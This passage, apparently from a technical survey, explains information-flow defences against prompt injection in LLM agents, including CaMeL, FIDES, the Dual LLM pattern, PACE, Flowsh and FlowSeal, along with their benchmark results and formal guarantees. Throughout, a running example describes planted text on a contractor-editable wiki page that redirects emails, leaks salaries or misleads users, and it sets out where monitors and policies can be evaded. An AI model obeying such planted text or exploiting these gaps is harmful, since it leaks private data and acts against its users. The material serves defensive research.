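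Sightline's guarantee is therefore statistical. Its threshold is set on labelled examples so that it misses about 1% of the real influences, and it then removes between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. Of 1,000 inputs, perhaps 130 would have no influence. Sightline would correctly remove the labels from 57 to 86 of these, and wrongly remove them from about nine inputs that did have influence. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through.

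The 1% figure holds on average for new cases that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A sentence that a contractor wrote specifically to look unused would not resemble them. Sightline is therefore a reasonable way to reduce needless warnings, but a poor basis for letting an assistant edit a page that outsiders can read.

### Tracing influence through meaning

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool for auditing what an agent has already done. While the agent runs, NeuroTaint records each step and marks text from untrusted sources. Afterwards, it searches the record for that text's influence, including where none of the original words remain.

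The method starts from actions that matter, such as sending an email, and works back to untrusted sources. It first checks the action's content for a random marker that it had attached to the source, then for text shared with the source, then for similar meaning, using embeddings like those used in search. Finally, it compares the action with small pieces of the source, since one planted sentence barely affects the overall meaning of a long page.

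If none of these finds a match, the source may still have caused the action. The contractor's sentence could lead an assistant to send a message to a different address even if none of its words appear in the message. In such cases, NeuroTaint has a language model compare two versions of the log, one with the source replaced by neutral text, and judge whether the agent would have done the same thing in both. It also stores its labels with anything the agent saves to memory, so it can connect a message sent on Thursday with a page the agent read on Monday.

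Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted text influences an important action in 200 of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of these influences and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.928. It found 88% of the influences that depended on similar meaning and 93% of those that left no trace in the content. FIDES, the agent design by Costa and colleagues, scored 0.522.

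The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which is designed to stop forbidden actions, not to explain past ones. It also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a problem with how Cai and colleagues connected it to them than a weakness of the method. Without those four, its score would be about 0.58, still far behind. On InjecAgent, the two systems did almost equally well.

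NeuroTaint's labels are estimates, each with a confidence score. When the evidence is a model's judgment of what the agent would have done, the score is the confidence that model reported. Cai and colleagues say it should not be read as a calibrated probability. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the expected influences. This is partly because a stronger model more often ignores planted text, and the test counts those cases as misses even though there was no influence to find.

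Citations can't replace labels, because they list only the sources that support an answer. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a tool's output can affect a decision without justifying it. The on-call guide might fully support the number in Ana's answer, while the contractor's sentence is why the assistant mentioned that number rather than another. A perfect set of citations would then list the guide and leave out the supplier page.

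The audit takes about a quarter of a second for each unit of the agent's work, and nobody has to wait for it because it runs afterwards. If the pay bands turned up on the supplier page, the audit could help Chloe identify the text that probably prompted the edit, but the contractor might already have read the pay bands by then.

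## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions

Chloe can use an audit to learn why the salary figures ended up on the supplier page, but to prevent the edit, the system has to act earlier. One way is to keep the planner from reading the contractor's sentence, as f-secure does by giving its planner references in place of untrusted text. The hard part is letting the assistant do something useful with text its planner hasn't read.

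### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building an assistant from two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses tools. A quarantined model with no tools reads anything an outsider might have written. A controller, an ordinary program, passes material between them.

Suppose Chloe asks for a summary of the supplier page. The controller fetches the page and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as $VAR1, similar to f-secure's references. The quarantined model summarises the page, and the result is named $VAR2. The privileged model never receives the summary's text and uses only this name to instruct the controller to show the summary to Chloe.

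Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build, and a single bug that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use a manipulated summary to try to persuade the user to copy private data somewhere.

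The pattern has another weakness, which Willison didn't notice at the time. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send the gateway's error log to the support address on the supplier page. The privileged model makes the right plan, and the contractor's sentence can't change it. But the quarantined model has to find the address on a page that contains the sentence, and the sentence may lead it to return a different address. The assistant would then send the log to a stranger, even though it followed the plan correctly.

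### CaMeL: a program written before anything is read

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Ana's request, the program might be:

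```
page = read_page("suppliers")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the gateway support address", page)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=read_log("gateway"))
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tracks how each value was derived from others. Since the page contains an outsider's text, the address is untrusted too. Each value carries tags that record its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they differ from Hardy's, which are permissions to use a file. When the program reaches the last line, a policy for the email tool checks the tags. The policy might allow the message to go to an address the company already knows and require Ana's approval for any other.

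CaMeL therefore checks the values in a plan as well as protecting the plan itself, but somebody has to write a policy for each tool. *SPA* points out that the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete. In a passage Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper also says that prompt injection is not yet solved, partly because users have to specify and maintain the policies.

Writing the program first also limits what it can do. The program has to pick values out of results the model hasn't seen, so developers must describe each tool's output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a modest, one-time job. The program can contain "if" statements, but only for situations the model anticipated. If Ana says "do whatever the on-call guide recommends", the model can't know which steps to write.

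The separation also helps protect confidentiality. The privileged model never receives the contents of a page, so a company could rent a powerful model for planning and run a small quarantined model on its own machines, which would keep the pay bands from reaching the outside provider.

### How FIDES decides what the planner may see

FIDES, the agent design by Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model chooses a tool, receives the result and chooses again. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can change its plan after reading a trusted page.

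Every message, tool call, argument and result in FIDES has a label with two parts, one for integrity and one for confidentiality. The planner's context has a label too. At the start, it contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request, which FIDES normally treats as trusted and public. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part v with the label of the context:

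if ℓ(v) → ℓ(context), show v to the planner

otherwise, store v in a variable and show only the variable's name

The arrow is Denning's notation for "may flow into". Only trusted text may flow into a trusted context, so the planner sees trusted text itself but only a name in place of untrusted text. FIDES hides text only when showing it would change the context's label, so its planner can use more information than one that never sees any tool result.

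The planner can pass a variable to a tool as an argument without opening it, and the argument keeps its own label. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable, labeled with the join of the labels of the context and everything the quarantined model read. As a last resort, the planner can open the variable. This adds the text to the context, whose label becomes stricter for the rest of the task.

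When the planner queries the quarantined model, it can require an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, one item from a list, or a record with certain fields. Constrained decoding enforces the type by ruling out any token that would break the format. FIDES adds the type to the label, so a policy can distinguish an untrusted "yes" from an untrusted paragraph. FIDES uses this to implement the narrow kind of endorsement in which an answer counts as trusted because it carries so little information.

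A policy engine, which is ordinary software, checks each tool call before it runs. For a consequential action, such as changing a page, the basic policy requires that the decision to call the tool and all its arguments be trusted:

ℓ(call) ⊕ ℓ(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ ℓ(aₙ) = trusted

A developer can relax this for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message. The other basic policy is for tools that send data d to a group of recipients R, all of whom must be allowed to read it:

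R ⊆ readers(d)

In later work on FIDES, a tool that sends data has to satisfy only one of the two policies. Suppose Chloe asks the assistant to send Ana a comparison based on the pay bands. If nothing untrusted is in the planner's context or the call's arguments, FIDES allows the call as a deliberate declassification. If the supplier page is in the context, the call has to pass the test on readers, and it fails because Ana isn't allowed to read the pay bands.

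### Paging the engineer named in the on-call guide

The payment gateway fails again, and Ana tells the assistant to page the engineer named in the on-call guide. The guide, which only staff can edit, names Ben. The company labels the guide trusted and the supplier page untrusted. Ana and Ben may read both pages, so only the integrity labels matter. Searching the wiki is always allowed. Paging somebody is a consequential action, so the policy requires the decision to page and the choice of person to be trusted, but allows the message to be untrusted.

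1. Ana's request enters the context, which is trusted.
2. The planner searches the wiki for the gateway's on-call engineer.
3. The search returns a chunk of the guide and a chunk of the supplier page. FIDES shows the planner the first and puts the second in a variable.
4. The planner reads Ben's name in the guide and proposes to page him. The context is still trusted, so the policy engine allows the call.

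The search retrieved the contractor's sentence, but it had no influence on what the assistant did. The outcome can be different if the planner tries to use the supplier page:

| Proposed call | Decision to call | Person | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page Ben, using only the guide | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Allowed |
| Page Ben, with a phone number that the quarantined model took from the supplier page | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Allowed |
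| Page Ben, after opening the supplier chunk | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Blocked |
| Page whoever the supplier page names, in free text | Trusted | Untrusted | Trusted | Blocked |
| Page whoever the supplier page names, chosen from Ana, Ben and Chloe | Trusted | Untrusted, one of three | Trusted | Allowed if the policy accepts a short list |

FIDES blocks the third call even if the contractor's sentence didn't affect the planner and the call would page the right person. This is an example of over-tainting. FIDES reports the refusal to the planner, but the context stays untrusted, so somebody has to approve the call or Ana has to start again.

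The last two rows would matter if the guide said to page whichever colleague the supplier page lists as this week's contact. If the quarantined model answered in free text, it could return anything, including a stranger's name or another instruction. With a fixed list, it can return only one of three names, though the contractor may still influence which one. A company could probably accept that risk when the tool only pages someone at night. The same list would be much more dangerous if the tool gave the chosen person administrator rights.

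All this assumes the search tool labels each chunk separately. If it puts one label on the whole result, the supplier chunk makes the guide untrusted too, and FIDES hides Ben's name from the planner.

### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Costa and colleagues divide tasks by whether the steps depend on what the tools return. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences, meaning tool calls and a final response, that would complete a task when the stored data is d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every possible d:

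⋂_d S(d) ≠ ∅

A task is data-independent if the assistant can choose the sequence of tool calls before reading any results, and data-dependent otherwise. The sequence can refer to an earlier result by name, so "send the supplier page to Ben" is data-independent because the assistant fetches and sends the page regardless of its contents. Ana's paging request is also data-independent, because the assistant can always search, extract a name and page that person. Working through the guide is data-dependent, because the assistant needs different tool calls if the instructions are to restart a service than if they are to phone the supplier.

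A planner can complete a data-independent task without reading any untrusted text, though it may need a quarantined model to extract or summarise information. If a data-dependent task depends on untrusted text, the planner needs some information from that text. It can request an answer of a fixed type, or it can open the variable holding the text and lose the ability to take most consequential actions.

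### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Most tests of these systems use a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built from four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or finding an appointment. Each environment also has its own attacker goals, and AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

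40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases

After each AgentDojo run, a program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool the judge too. A revised version of the benchmark, *agentdojo inspect*, adds attacks that steal data in bulk and an environment for command-line attacks, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

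Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. Against an ordinary planner running GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES without policy checks let 21 through, because nothing stopped its planner from opening a variable and continuing. With the checks, none succeeded, although AgentDojo's scoring counted three that Costa and colleagues rejected after examining them. One of their reasons for such corrections is that AgentDojo sometimes counted an attack as successful even though the policy had blocked the call.

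An ordinary planner with the same policy checks also stopped every attack, so the security comes from the checks. The variables make the agent more useful when those checks are in place. The table shows the share of tasks each planner completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
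| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four environments, FIDES's task completion rate averaged 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary planner's under the same enforcement. With o1, the gain was 16 points. FIDES did much worse than an agent with no protection, completing about 50% of tasks against 84% with GPT-4o.

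FIDES ought to refuse some of the tasks it fails to complete. Of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, 20 are data-dependent, and most of those are in the banking and Slack environments. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which no strict integrity policy could allow if outsiders can change the file. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o had difficulty handling variables. In the travel environment, many tools are safe to use in an untrusted context, so hiding text had little benefit and gave the model more chances to make mistakes. Switching to o1 raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

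These tests also gave FIDES nearly perfect labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack targets it, so the labels showed where the planted text could be. A company labelling its wiki doesn't know that. The version they tested left out answers of a fixed type, so the results don't show how well the three-name list would work.

### What CaMeL achieved in other people's tests

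*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tests CaMeL's released code on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw completed 59, though its attack success rate was not quite zero.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of the banking tasks. With its policies on, it blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with the policies off. The result was the same with both models they tried. Competitors ran both of these tests, and they have less reason to get the best out of somebody else's system. Even so, two groups working separately found that the system blocked every attack but became much less useful.

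Garby and colleagues also found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Writing the plan first should defeat those attacks without any policy. The other 47 need checks on the values.

Two attacks of the first kind still succeeded against CaMeL when its policies were off. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The planning model, which had never read the file, wrote a program that could read an instruction from it and call whichever tool the instruction named. This let the file's author control the tools.

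Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, can endorse untrusted data when a task requires it. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked it to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. Randori cannot determine from any label which payment the user would have wanted. With endorsement switched off, it blocked this attack but could no longer do some legitimate tasks.

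The two designs also differ in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL-style version added 1.88 times the tokens an undefended agent uses. The FIDES-style version added 29.6 times, because it resent the whole history to the planner at every step. The difference should be much smaller for a wiki assistant that makes two or three tool calls.

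### Asking a person

All of these systems can ask the user when a policy blocks a call. Willison doubted in 2023 that this would work, predicting "dialog fatigue", in which people learn to click OK as fast as they can. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The high approval rate alone proves little, because most requests are presumably fine. The falling attention is more worrying, since an attacker only needs the user to approve one malicious request carelessly.

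Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that flow control should reduce the number of requests, and that earlier tests hid this benefit. Those tests counted a task as failed if a policy blocked it. They then compared the result with an unprotected agent that acted freely, although real products usually make such an agent ask before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues instead measure the share of n tasks that an agent can complete with at most k approvals:

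TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with at most k approvals) / n

At k = 0, the agent has to work alone. With no limit on k, the measure shows only whether the agent can complete the task.

They tested this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. Over five runs, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run for the tasks it completed. Adding labels, so that it asked only when a call broke a policy, reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. With no approvals at all, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%, so by these measures flow control makes an agent more independent.

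Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the planner must give a reason and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without help. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

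Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each resulting action. Suppose the contractor lists ten corrections on the supplier page, and Chloe asks the assistant to make them. After opening the list, FIDES would need her approval for each change. Prudentia can show her the list once and, if she endorses it, make all ten changes. This is less tiring but riskier if she reads carelessly, because an eleventh line she overlooks gets the same trust as the rest. Prudentia doesn't offer a similar option for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to release private data depends too much on the situation for a blanket decision.

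These figures count requests and assume that people approve the harmless ones and reject attacks. The experiment didn't test whether people can spot an attack. Labels should make that easier, because the system can use them to show the user where the text came from and who would receive the data. At three in the morning, Ana could judge a request more easily if it said "this request depends on text the contractor can edit" instead of "allow this action?" But an attacker may be able to influence what the request displays, and Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a safe request to future work.

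### Memory, permissions and the command line

FIDES and CaMeL protect one request at a time, so they don't cover text that an assistant saves to its memory, as in CoSnitch. *SPA* stores each result with its label. On a later request, the planner sees a trusted description of the saved item, such as "gateway supplier's phone number", but not the item itself. When the plan runs, *SPA* retrieves the item with its original label, so saving the contractor's text doesn't make it trusted.

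SPA is also stricter about planning. The planner writes one complete plan per request in a small language with six kinds of step, and a program checks all the flows before the first tool runs. If the plan fails, SPA ends the request instead of generating another plan, so nobody can use the refusals to work towards a plan that passes. To test memory, the researchers turned AgentDojo's tasks into series of linked requests. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on the linked requests and never on the original tasks. Turning on flow control reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked requests and from 53.0% to 29.0% on the originals, mostly because legitimate tasks also needed to act on outside data.

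*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed for agents whose planners do read untrusted text. It turns the user's request into a limited set of permissions covering the purpose, resources, allowed arguments, budget and expiry time. Just before each tool call, it works out what the call would change and checks this against the permissions. Text from a page can't add to them. If Ana asks the assistant to page an engineer and the assistant tries to edit the supplier page, PACE can block the edit without determining whether the contractor's sentence caused it. PACE has less to check a call against when the request doesn't name the target, as in "page the engineer named in the guide".

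PACE also traces possible paths from untrusted or private data to a harmful action and blocks the call if it finds one. On eight benchmarks with three families of models, it had the lowest attack success rate, alone or tied, in 76 of 79 comparisons. It completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an agent with no defence, a far smaller loss than with the strict systems. However, the version that Li and colleagues tested does not have their full guarantee. If the user's request authorises a call's effects, this version can restore the call after the path check has blocked it. In a small test, an attacker who adapted to the defence failed on all 30 targets, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

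Flowsh, the system by Kim and colleagues, extends flow control to the command line. An assistant might use a script to compare a hundred wiki pages, and nobody can reliably tell from a command what it will read or change. Flowsh watches the command while it runs and adds the label of every file or web response the command reads. It keeps changes to files in a separate layer and applies them only if they pass the policy or the user approves them. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. Labels stay attached to saved files, as the document's label would have needed to in the ReLeak attack.

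Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that had to request approval for anything it couldn't guarantee was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. None of 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded when Flowsh ran without approvals, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

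### What developers can use today

Microsoft has included FIDES as an experimental feature in its Agent Framework since May 2026. By default, it hides untrusted tool results in variables and sends questions about them to a quarantined model. A company could use it to build a wiki assistant if its developers label the data sources and write the policies.

GitHub's command-line assistant, Copilot CLI, also has experimental flow control, according to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*. Users have to switch it on, and it enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its service can now label results, but like GitHub's integrity filter, it treats private repositories as trusted.

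Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels and policies to tools that lack them. One sample policy covers messages to a Teams channel. It allows the message if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and, if any of them isn't allowed to read the content, prompts the user to decide whether to send it. For each new tool, though, a developer has to describe its output, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy.

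Agent Framework's default for unlabelled tools matters more for a wiki than any of these features. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats everything the tool returns as trusted and public. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. Until the default changes, an assistant with an unlabelled wiki connector will pass the contractor's sentence to its planner as trusted text, and the integrity check will let the planner act on it.

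## What a flow-control guarantee promises and leaves out

If Ana's company changes that default, labels its wiki connector and writes a policy for every tool, it has a guarantee about what its assistant won't do, whatever the contractor puts on the supplier page. But the guarantee is weaker than non-interference, and it doesn't cover some of the harm a page can do.

### Copying data and influencing a choice

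An explicit flow copies data into an output. If Chloe's assistant reads the pay bands and writes a salary on the supplier page, that is an explicit flow, even if the assistant rounds the figure or converts it to another currency.

In an implicit flow, data affects which action the assistant takes. Suppose the assistant uses salary data to compare the cost of hiring with the cost of keeping a supplier, and looks up the supplier's online price list only if hiring is more expensive. The web address is the same whatever the salaries are, and no figure leaves the company. But a supplier who knows how the assistant works can check the web server's log for a visit and learn whether hiring is more expensive.

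In an ordinary program, analysts can look for implicit flows at the branches, such as "if" statements. As Cai and colleagues point out, an agent makes these choices in natural-language reasoning instead. To handle this, FIDES puts the label of the planner's whole context on everything the planner writes. Once the planner has read the pay bands, even the sentence "prices look fine" gets the label {Chloe}, and a policy on readers keeps it off the supplier page. That policy doesn't block the visit to the price list if the company lets the assistant read public web pages at any time, which is a reasonable thing to allow.

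### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues show that tracking labels in this way can enforce a combination of explicit secrecy and safety. The first term comes from *Explicit Secrecy*, in which Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues observed that many programs tracked "tainted" data although nobody had precisely defined what security this provided.

Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of all the data the tools can reach, identical except for the secrets. Write =_L for "looks the same to an outsider", and let g₁ be the steps the assistant takes when it starts from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

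if d₁ =_L d₂, then g₁(d₁) =_L g₁(d₂)

The steps stay fixed and only the secrets change. Non-interference also lets the assistant choose its steps again for the second version. If it then takes the steps g₂, the requirement becomes

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g₁(d₁) =_L g₂(d₂)

When the assistant copies a salary, one of its steps is "write the top salary on the supplier page". Running that step with different salaries gives a different page, so the assistant fails both tests. In the other example, the step is "fetch the price list", which has the same effect whatever the salaries are, so the assistant passes the test for explicit secrecy. It still fails the test for non-interference, because it would not have fetched the list if the salaries had been lower.

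One choice between two actions reveals at most one bit. That is often harmless, but ten such choices could in principle identify one salary out of 1,024 possibilities.

In the technical sense used here, a safety property is a rule that a program can check against the record of actions so far, such as "never edit a page after opening untrusted text". FIDES's ban on consequential actions in an untrusted context is such a rule, and it provides most of the protection against the contractor's sentence.

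Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy because non-interference would restrict an agent too much. Under non-interference, once the assistant had used a tool that might read a secret, it could no longer use any tool whose effects outsiders might see. Chloe's assistant could check the supplier's prices and then read the pay bands, but not the other way round. Web browsers make a similar compromise. In *We are Family*, Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld describe an "unsettling gap" between full flow control, which offers formal guarantees but has had little practical impact, and simple taint tracking, which helps find bugs but lacks formal assurance.

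The company can still guarantee non-interference for Ben, because his filtered searches never give the model the pay bands. The weaker property is for assistants like Chloe's, which must read the secret to do their job.

The guarantee also rests on simplifications. Costa and colleagues treat the model as deterministic, assume outsiders can't see the exchanges between planner and model, and leave out what somebody might learn from timing or the length of network messages.

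### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Explicit secrecy can be too weak for an agent, and non-interference can be too strong. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) proposes comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The monitor is the program that allows or refuses each tool call.

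A leak consists of two runs in which the attacker supplies the same text, the secrets differ, and the attacker sees different results. An agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets σ₁ and σ₂,

the agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ the reference agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂)

The attacker may need different text to get the leak from the reference agent. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A planted instruction makes the assistant send it to somebody who hasn't asked. This violates non-interference, but the attacker could have gotten the calendar by asking for a meeting, so the agent is relatively secure. If another instruction makes the assistant add a password reset code, the agent is not relatively secure, because no meeting request would have produced the code.

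Dongol points out an odd consequence of the definition. Suppose an assistant is meant to tell people whether their guess at a secret number is right. For any two numbers, some guess tells them apart. A planted instruction that makes the assistant reveal the number outright therefore adds no new leak under the definition, although the attacker learns in one step what might otherwise have taken thousands of guesses. A stricter version of the definition rules this out by fixing the attacker's input to the reference agent before considering the secrets.

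Dongol applied the main definition to 25 small agents. Ten are secure against the attacks considered, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on conditions such as what the attacker can see. The table gives some of the verdicts.

| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the sending tools no later than the first untrusted read | Secure | The monitor refuses the planted call |
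| Withdraw them afterwards | Leaks | Planted text can act in the gap |
| Mark untrusted text and ask the model not to obey it | Leaks unless the model complies | Nothing outside the model enforces the marking |
| Have the user approve the next use of a tool | Leaks | Planted text can use the approval first |
| Have the user approve an exact message | Secure unless the attacker can see timing | Only the approved message can go out |
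| Use two models without labels | Leaks | The quarantined model can quote private notes in its answer |
| Use two models and label the data | Secure unless refusals reveal the message | The monitor also refuses the honest reply |
| Use the same labels, but let the answer decide which of two fixed messages to send | Leaks | The choice is an implicit flow |

The last agent shows how explicit secrecy and relative security differ. Both messages are public, so every call passes the label check and the agent satisfies explicit secrecy, yet the attacker learns something about the private notes from which message arrives. Dongol modelled these labels on CaMeL's normal mode, not its strict mode, which is designed to close this gap. Under its published rules, FIDES would probably block the call too, because its planner would have to open the answer to choose a message, and the answer's label would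 then apply to whatever it sent.

The first row of the table is a special case of a general theorem. Any plan is relatively secure if the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently withdrawing every tool that planted text could call. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call, and that the model doesn't use the secret to decide when to obey. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but learns nothing from their number or timing. Under this rule, a wiki assistant would lose the ability to edit pages or send messages as soon as the supplier page entered the context.

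The proof assistant Isabelle has checked all the proofs, about 31,600 lines that Dongol generated with Claude's help. This leaves little doubt that the theorems follow from the definitions, but somebody still has to decide whether the definitions fit a particular product. The definitions require a plan that exists before the agent reads any untrusted text, which excludes agents that choose each action as they go, as FIDES's planner does. They also cover only leaks. If the contractor's sentence made the assistant delete the on-call guide without revealing anything, the assistant could still count as relatively secure. An assistant whose monitor refused every call could also count as relatively secure, so a company has to measure usefulness separately.

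### Leaks without planted instructions

An outsider may not need to plant an instruction if the assistant will answer a cleverly framed request. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026), Shim, Karim and colleagues studied assistants that hold one person's private data and handle messages from other people. They built FlowSeal, a defence that uses flow control to determine what information may leave the assistant.

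FlowSeal records who owns each protected item and who may receive it. A program outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows messages to approved recipients and blocks messages to blacklisted ones. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the proposed message with the protected records and returns one word, "safe" or "blocked". The agent can also ask the data's owner for permission.

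The main tests used 105 simulated scenarios, each run three times, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with defences that rely on instructions to the model. One of these told the model to verify who was asking and to wait for the owner's consent before sharing anything. It had held up well against earlier attacks, which extracted 2% to 3% of the private items. It did much worse against three new kinds of request:

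| How the private data gets out | Items leaked, instructions only | Items leaked, FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent contributes it to a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| The agent reveals it by what it leaves uncorrected | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| The request and the disclosure use separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The attack in the middle row is close to an implicit flow. The agent writes nothing private, but the entries it leaves in a list show which ones are true. In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack extracted 34.7% of the private items from an agent with a different privacy checker and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

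FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the consent instructions and 75.9% for the best alternative. It fell much further behind when the task itself involved private data. When the owner was willing to consent and sharing was the right outcome, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the items, while the other defences in that test delivered 61.0% to 85.6%. The agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal, so much of the information never arrived.

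Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal never sends anything derived from a protected record to an unauthorised recipient unless the language model that checks messages makes a mistake. That is a large exception, because the labels only determine when to call the checker, and its probabilistic judgement then decides most of the difficult cases. When the researchers replaced its verdict with "blocked" every time, 1.3% of items leaked on the shared-page attack, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they replaced it with "safe", 24.9% leaked.

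The study also left out prompt injection, partly because newer models resist it better. An outsider's text could still reach the checker inside the message it examines, and nobody tested what happens if that text is addressed to the checker. Shim and colleagues wrongly write that FIDES leaves policy enforcement to the language model, when it uses ordinary software. They did not test FIDES, which could block the same disclosures if the system labelled the outsider's request as untrusted, but might allow them if the request arrived as an ordinary user message.

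### A page that triggers a tool call

Flow control works best when the contractor's sentence tries to make the assistant edit a page or send a message, the case FIDES was built for. Even then, the protection depends on what the policy checks. In the AgentDojo tests, the policy for payments checked only whether the decision to pay was trusted, not where the account number came from. Under that policy, an assistant could decide to pay a supplier on Chloe's instructions, take the account number from a page the contractor had edited, and send the money to the wrong account. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, but a company that copied the policy would be exposed to this one. Costa and colleagues' stricter policy, which also requires trusted arguments, is better for payments.

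### A page that only makes the answer false

Suppose the supplier page makes the assistant give Ana a wrong phone number. This breaks neither of FIDES's basic policies, because the assistant runs no tool and leaks no secret. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default. When a planted sentence in AgentDojo made the assistant praise a particular destination, they did not count it as a real injection, because it changed neither the plan nor who could see private data.

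It makes sense for a proof to stop there, but that leaves a risk for Ana, who will act on the answer herself. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, list such harms among those that controlling an agent's actions can't prevent. They expect the problem to grow as agents write more of the text that people act on.

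FIDES could also check replies. If it allowed only trusted text in them, the contractor could no longer mislead Ana through the supplier page, but she would also lose every correct number on it. It would be better to show her the label. FIDES can keep an untrusted passage in a variable until the reply is displayed, so the interface can identify which words came from untrusted text. The interface could mark the phone number with "from the supplier page, which an outside contractor can edit" and link to the page's history.

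A warning like this helps only if Ana can act on it. At three in the morning, she can't easily check a phone number except by ringing it. The company would do better to keep staff-checked emergency numbers in the on-call guide and have the assistant prefer that source. A number labelled as trusted could still be wrong.

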